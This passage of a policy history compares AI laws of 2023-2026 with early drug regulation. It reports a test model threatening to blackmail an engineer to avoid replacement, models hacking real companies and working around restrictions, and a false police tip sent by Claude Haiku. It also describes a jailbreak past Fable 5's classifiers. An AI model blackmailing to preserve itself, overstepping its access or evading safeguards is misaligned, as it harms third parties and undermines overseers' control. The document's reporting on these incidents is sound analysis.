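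Hindsight affects the answers too. Congress acted after the Tulsa children died but not after the Jamaica ginger poisonings, so it is easy to conclude that the public identified with the children and not with the Jamaica ginger victims. The cases are also not independent, since the FDA could delay thalidomide only because of the law that followed Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Research on other kinds of disaster has a similar problem. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) is the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its authors acknowledge that they studied cases in which regulation typically did change after a crisis, as they wanted to know how it changed, not whether it would. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant change, and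 the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a change that no crisis preceded. According to a publisher's summary of the book, governments' responses range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards. Counting every new law as a success would therefore overstate what disasters achieve.

Some researchers have avoided the problem by starting from the events. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo and colleagues followed outbreaks of several infectious diseases from 1995 to 2020, including ones that had little effect, and counted how often each appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*. But their counts measure attention, which did not reliably lead to legislation in the medicine cases. A comparable study of medicines would begin with every known poisoning between 1879 and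 1962, record what newspapers and officials knew at the time, and only then look up what Congress did.

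## 2023 to early June 2026: voluntary promises and the first binding AI laws

In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models for dangers before releasing them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish "frameworks" explaining which risks they would treat as intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Nothing obliged a company to keep these promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and faced no penalty.

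The United States briefly had a binding rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China's rules have lasted longer. Since August 2023 companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This is a kind of premarket review, though it mainly concerns what the chatbot may say.

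### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *AI Act*, the Commission's summary of the law, justifies it on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection was fair. That reason would have been familiar to critics of patent medicines. The summary does not mention a disaster. In the Netherlands, tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but the Commission had published its plan for AI rules eleven months earlier.

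The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Parliament and the member states added them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made such models famous. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise put light duties on the developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the developers of the most powerful.

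Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can add other models based on their abilities or number of users.

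The act applies in stages, and an amending law known as the AI Omnibus has changed some of the dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children |
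| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, and that industry and member states had complained about the pace. The lawyer Sarah Pearce notes that the general-purpose rules kept their original timetable. However, providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

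For a year, the duties on general-purpose models were law but the Commission could not enforce them. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with yearly sales of 10 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 300 million euros.

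The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after that summer's incidents involving AI agents, a spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In 1937, by contrast, the FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because its name was false. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). National authorities, which will enforce many of the high-risk rules, are less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission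 which office would be its point of contact.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. It required outside audits and, before training began, safety measures that included the ability to shut a model down completely. It also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for repeat offences.

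Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use them. But he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he asked a group of experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others, to recommend a policy. The next bill, SB 53, was much narrower and based on the group's report, according to an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators (*SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

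SB 53 covers developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Most of its duties, and all of its fines, apply only to "large" developers, with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a large developer must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and any role outsiders played in them;
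- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but their model reports need only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. No frontier developer may punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

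The law made the voluntary frameworks binding, since a company can now be liable for breaking its own. But the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The 1906 drug act had a similar weakness, because a medicine outside the official books had to meet only the standard its maker claimed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with the law by publishing a short, general framework while its competitors publish detailed ones.

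Two other provisions are narrower than they first appear. The ban on misleading statements about risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This test is stricter than that of the Sherley Amendment of 1912, under which sincerity alone protected the seller of a useless diabetes remedy. The definition of a critical incident mostly covers cases in which someone has already been hurt. If a model broke into another company's computers, the developer might not have to report it unless the break-in injured someone or caused enormous losses, or the model deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

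The law followed neither a disaster nor a press campaign comparable to the one in *Collier's*. The committee's evidence came mostly from experiments. In one classroom exercise, students took less than an hour to identify four viruses or bacteria that could cause a pandemic and get instructions for making them, using chatbots. In a test by Anthropic, a model facing replacement threatened to blackmail an engineer. Experts supplied the reasons for the law, and campaign groups including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill.

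Industry mainly influenced how strict the bill was. Anthropic supported it, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other trade bodies opposed it unless the legislature amended it. To satisfy critics, its sponsors dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from 10 million dollars to 1 million and raised the revenue threshold from 100 million to 500 million. Anthropic's support does not fit the usual account of regulatory capture, because small firms were largely exempt. The law could still help Anthropic against large rivals that disclosed less, and complying required little of Anthropic, which already published a framework.

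### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on release and brought the act close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

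The act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and requires the same kinds of framework and report, but the law firm Davis Polk lists several differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. An office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will oversee the act and can write regulations. Large developers must also file a statement with the department before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The act does not include whistleblower protection. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

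The sponsors also relied on expert warnings. Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), cites the International AI Safety Report, in which advisers from 30 countries warned of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The press release mentions no past harm. It also accuses technology lobbyists and investors of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill. That is a campaigner's description, but the lower fines and the missing ban on release show that the opponents got much of what they wanted.

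Illinois's legislature passed a third law of this type in spring 2026, and as of early June the governor had not yet signed it. It requires the independent audits that California had dropped.

### Laws that followed the deaths of young chatbot users

Chatbot laws have a different history because there were victims. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Newspapers and television covered both cases widely, and Garcia campaigned for California's chatbot bill, SB 243. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, one of more than a dozen AI laws California enacted that autumn,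 according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which imitate a personal relationship. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content, and the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least 1,000 dollars per violation, whereas only the attorney general can bring a case over a company's duties under SB 53.

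New York had already put a shorter rule of this kind into its 2025 budget. Other states followed, including Idaho with its Conversational AI Safety Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* counted five major chatbot bills in Congress by June 2026, none of which had become law.

The deaths were few and months apart, like those from headache powders in 1905, but they were much easier to connect to a product because the families could show a court or a legislator the saved conversations. The victims were also children, like most of those in Tulsa in 1937. It was still hard to prove that a chatbot had caused a suicide, and OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible for Raine's death.

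Despite the deaths, Newsom vetoed the strictest bill before him, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have let children use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harming them. Newsom feared it would amount to a complete ban for minors.

The EU's ban on sexual-image systems also followed a visible harm. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The EU then added the ban to the Omnibus, which mainly gave companies more time to comply.

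### How strict the new laws are

The AI laws mostly resemble the two milder kinds of medicine rule, labelling laws and policing after the fact.

| Law | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Labelling law, plus a duty to reduce risks that officials police after the fact |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Closest to premarket review, though most makers will assess their own systems |
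| SB 53 | Labelling law, with policing of the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus registration of large developers |
| SB 243 | Labelling law and required safeguards, policed through private lawsuits |

New York's registration rule looks a little like the licensing of vaccine makers in 1902, except that vaccine makers had to pass an inspection, while an AI developer only has to identify itself and its owners and pay its share of the costs. Neither the EU nor the United States requires official approval before a developer releases a frontier model.

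The EU's general-purpose rules and SB 53 show most clearly that binding AI rules can pass without a catastrophe. But in California and New York, governors and legislators removed the provisions that could have kept a model off the market, and the EU postponed the rules that companies must meet before selling a high-risk system. Without a disaster, it was easier to require companies to disclose risks than to stop them from selling. The American pesticide and food additive laws of the 1950s also passed without a disaster, but they extended an approach that Congress had adopted after the elixir deaths.

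### The fight over preemption

Many AI companies and Republican politicians wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 supporters put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and later offered to shorten it to five years. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones, so even senators who wanted uniform rules had reason to vote against it.

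On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, signing an order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrode it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), New York and California were by then setting the rules for frontier companies in practice, because Congress had not agreed on any.

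On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had long wanted preemption. Bullock writes that Trahan agreed to support the bill after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. The draft therefore responded to a danger that a company had disclosed before the danger caused a catastrophe.

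The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, it would make much of SB 53 federal law. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent auditor within a year, and again every six months. Penalties could reach a million dollars a day. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies would have to report incidents even if nobody had been harmed, which California does not generally require.

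Food manufacturers made a similar request around 1900 because they wanted uniform rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for the draft. But the food firms had a stronger complaint, because the state label laws contradicted one another. By contrast, New York rewrote its AI law to match California's, and a company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both states' deadlines. The food firms also asked for a federal law that would regulate them, whereas the 2025 moratorium would only have removed state rules. The 2026 draft is much closer to what the food firms wanted.

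People disagree about how many state laws the draft would displace. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes the preemption as narrow and temporary. Trahan's office said the draft would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law, on watermarks. The draft exempts laws about how companies offer or use a finished model, which seems to protect chatbot laws.

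Bullock doubts that judges would read it so narrowly. The modern version of the 1906 meat inspection law stops states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California instead banned the sale of certain meat, but in *National Meat Association v. Harris* the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law that requires a chatbot to be safe for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train the model. This is a prediction, since no existing preemption law uses the draft's exact wording, but it would explain why child safety groups opposed a bill about frontier models.

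Bullock's larger objection is that the draft would also block stronger state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He calls it the best federal framework so far but thinks that, for that reason, it would do more harm than good as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying it would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labor groups objected too. The sponsors had published the draft for comment but had not introduced it as a bill by 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against one of Anthropic's models.

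## June to December 2026: AI incidents, executive action and bills in Congress

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. Over the next six months, AI models broke into real companies' computers, hackers used AI more, and members of Congress introduced bills much stricter than the 4 June draft. The federal measures of this period differed widely in legal force.

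| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on frontier AI | 2 June | Binds federal agencies; developers take part if they choose |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 to 30 June | Law, then withdrawn |
| Testing framework under the order | Final by 3 August | Voluntary |
| Accord between the White House and six companies | 29 September, with dates added on 3 December | Promise without penalties |
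| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July, later revised | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Early December | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Early December | Discussion draft |

Only the export controls forced a company to do anything, and they lasted 18 days.

### The executive order of 2 June

The order was mainly about hacking. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's first fears to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA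 for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both versions ruled out such a regulator.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of how well a model can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would have a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building crossed the threshold, let officials examine the model for up to 30 days, and choose with them which "trusted partners" would get it early. The order counts the 30 days back from that early release, although news reports often described a review 30 days before public release.

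A developer that declined faced no penalty. According to the order's text, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also created no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that cooperated gained no legal protection.

Other sections directed agencies to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find and repair software flaws together. The Attorney General was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That section was written for cases with a human culprit, but no human had intended several of the summer's break-ins.

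### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners who used it to defend their systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous.

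A jailbreak is a technique for getting around such safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

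On 12 June Anthropic received a directive that barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

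The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Administration officials described a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which cited an anonymous official.

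The government has published no evidence for that description, and Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the problem down. But Anthropic's claim is specific enough that anyone with access to the older models and the Amazon report could check it. The company also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

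The official mainly complained that Anthropic had not taken the request for repairs seriously enough, and said the company had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Several of Fox's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. If so, the test came a week after Trump signed the order and about eight weeks before the framework for carrying it out was ready.

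Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", the danger that the technology would reach the wrong hands. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, to work with officials on standards for later models and to tell them about malicious activity. *Anthropic's AI models are back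 online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Under the 1906 drug act, officials could show that a listed drug was impure because the *Pharmacopoeia* contained a test for it. Anthropic began drafting a similar standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. But the scale is voluntary, and companies are writing it to rate jailbreaks of their own products.

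### The case that this was licensing in disguise

At about the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and the company delayed the wider release, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The Cato Institute, the libertarian organisation that also criticises the 1962 drug amendments, argued that the two episodes had turned the voluntary process into "a licensing system in disguise". According to Cato, the administration had promised in the order that nobody would need permission to release a model, but then used export controls, which no one had expected, to take a released model off the market. Other developers could see what might happen if they refused a request, so requests now worked like commands. It concluded that companies needed the government's permission in practice, without knowing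 what would make a model safe enough to receive it.

Cato dislikes the FDA's system of approving drugs, but prefers it to this one because the FDA works under a statute. The 1938 drug act supports Cato's point, since it gave a maker facing refusal the right to a hearing and an appeal to a court. Anthropic received a letter that did not explain the security concern in detail, and it got its model back through private talks.

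Cato's argument is weaker where it concludes that companies which refuse testing will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused. It had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with American and British government experts, among others. Its case shows instead that taking part in testing did not protect the company. The GPT-5.6 delay is better evidence for Cato's conclusion, because OpenAI complied with a request that had no legal force.

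Anthropic, which wants more regulation than Cato does, made much the same complaint. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in a statute. It also warned that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to the whole industry would halt nearly every new model.

The FDA had been in a similar position in 1937, when it could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because its name was false. In 2026 Congress had given no agency the power to recall an AI model for being unsafe, so the Commerce Department used a law about foreigners' access to American technology. But the elixir had already killed dozens of people when the seizures began, whereas nobody had reported an attack that used the Amazon technique.

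### Models that broke into real companies

More incidents that summer came from developers' own tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its newest models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. The models were told to break into a simulated network and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real systems. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code.

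Anthropic first attributed the break-ins to a "misunderstanding", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. Its later analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It classed this as misaligned behavior, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which did not include a separate case reported by British government testers. The bad test setup explains how the models reached the internet but does not fully explain why they continued.

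Other companies had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one to CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The break-in that drew the most attention involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it set off that summer's push for safety measures. Duball also cites a *New York Times* investigation, which drew on company emails and found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months earlier.

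In all these cases, the people harmed were the owners of the systems, who had not agreed to any test. Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged what their models had done, and SiliconANGLE also lists OpenAI among the companies that disclosed break-ins. The law probably did not require these disclosures, because California's SB 53 likely does not count a break-in as a critical incident if it injured nobody and the model did not hide it. Officials and the public therefore depended on the developers' candor for much of what they knew.

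On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework and would discuss it with the industry the following day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not disclose its contents. The June order's 60-day deadline for the framework had expired on 1 August, so its timing is not evidence of a response to the break-ins.

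The legal group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI is responsible even though its model acted autonomously. The outcome will also matter to other developers. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it was unclear which laws applied.

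### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of the cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

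The website had marked the tip as spam, so it is unlikely to have misled an investigation. The police objected mainly to how long Anthropic took to notify them. Anthropic needed about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the department called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026). This was among the least harmful of the incidents, but the public could easily understand it because an AI had sent police a false tip about a murder.

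### Attacks by people, and weak encryption

In the autumn, more of the harm came from people who deliberately used AI to cause it. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with stolen access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks used familiar methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

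Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day, in the spring. The figures cover all such breaches, and although many probably involved AI, nobody has established how many. On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

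The victims were companies, public bodies and the people whose data they held. Government agencies revealed the attacks, as they had not done with most of the summer's break-ins, and responded with warnings and security advice. A rule for American developers would have had a limited effect on attackers who used open models, since anyone can copy those models and run them privately.

The last shock of the period, which had no known victims, came in early December, when it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, each company had made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards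 for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

The companies had told the US government before they told the public. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real and new but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). It was a good outcome for a voluntary system that two competitors shared a dangerous discovery with officials before anyone used it, but the companies alone decided whom to tell and when.

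### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September the heads of several AI companies met Trump at the White House and agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Later reports list SpaceX in xAI's place, because SpaceX owns xAI.

The companies promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
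- staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems;
- assessments by independent outsiders;
- an independent committee of the board to review progress.

The accord contained no way to enforce its commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Asked about misuse, he said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has had power over deceptive business practices since 1938 and would be the obvious agency to pursue a company that broke a public promise. Trump continued to oppose legislation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

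The promises had no dates for two months. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed to the following timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, took it from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
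|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to convene the independent board committee |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting gave the agreement more weight. Setting dates does make a broken promise easier to spot, but Semafor also called the agreement "nonbinding", and several of the promises require little. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, and the last item commits it only to "aim" for a meeting.

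The companies also did not agree to wait for an auditor's verdict before releasing a model, so they could keep all these promises and still release a model that their auditors thought dangerous. After thalidomide, British drug makers had voluntarily agreed to wait for a committee's verdict before releasing a drug.

### How the bills became stricter

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four cosponsors from both parties, introduced the central part of the 4 June draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The initials stand for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

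The July bill was meant to fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that developers write their own safety frameworks. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license private "independent verification organizations". These organizations would judge whether a very large developer's framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it. A separate auditor would then certify that the developer was following it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, liked that the Commerce Department itself would step in only if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

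Like the June draft, the bill counted some incidents that hurt nobody, including loss of control over a model, so it might have covered the summer's break-ins.

The sponsors still wanted one national rule, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The national rule was the bill's most disputed feature. In the week the June draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation had started running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Roll Call quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

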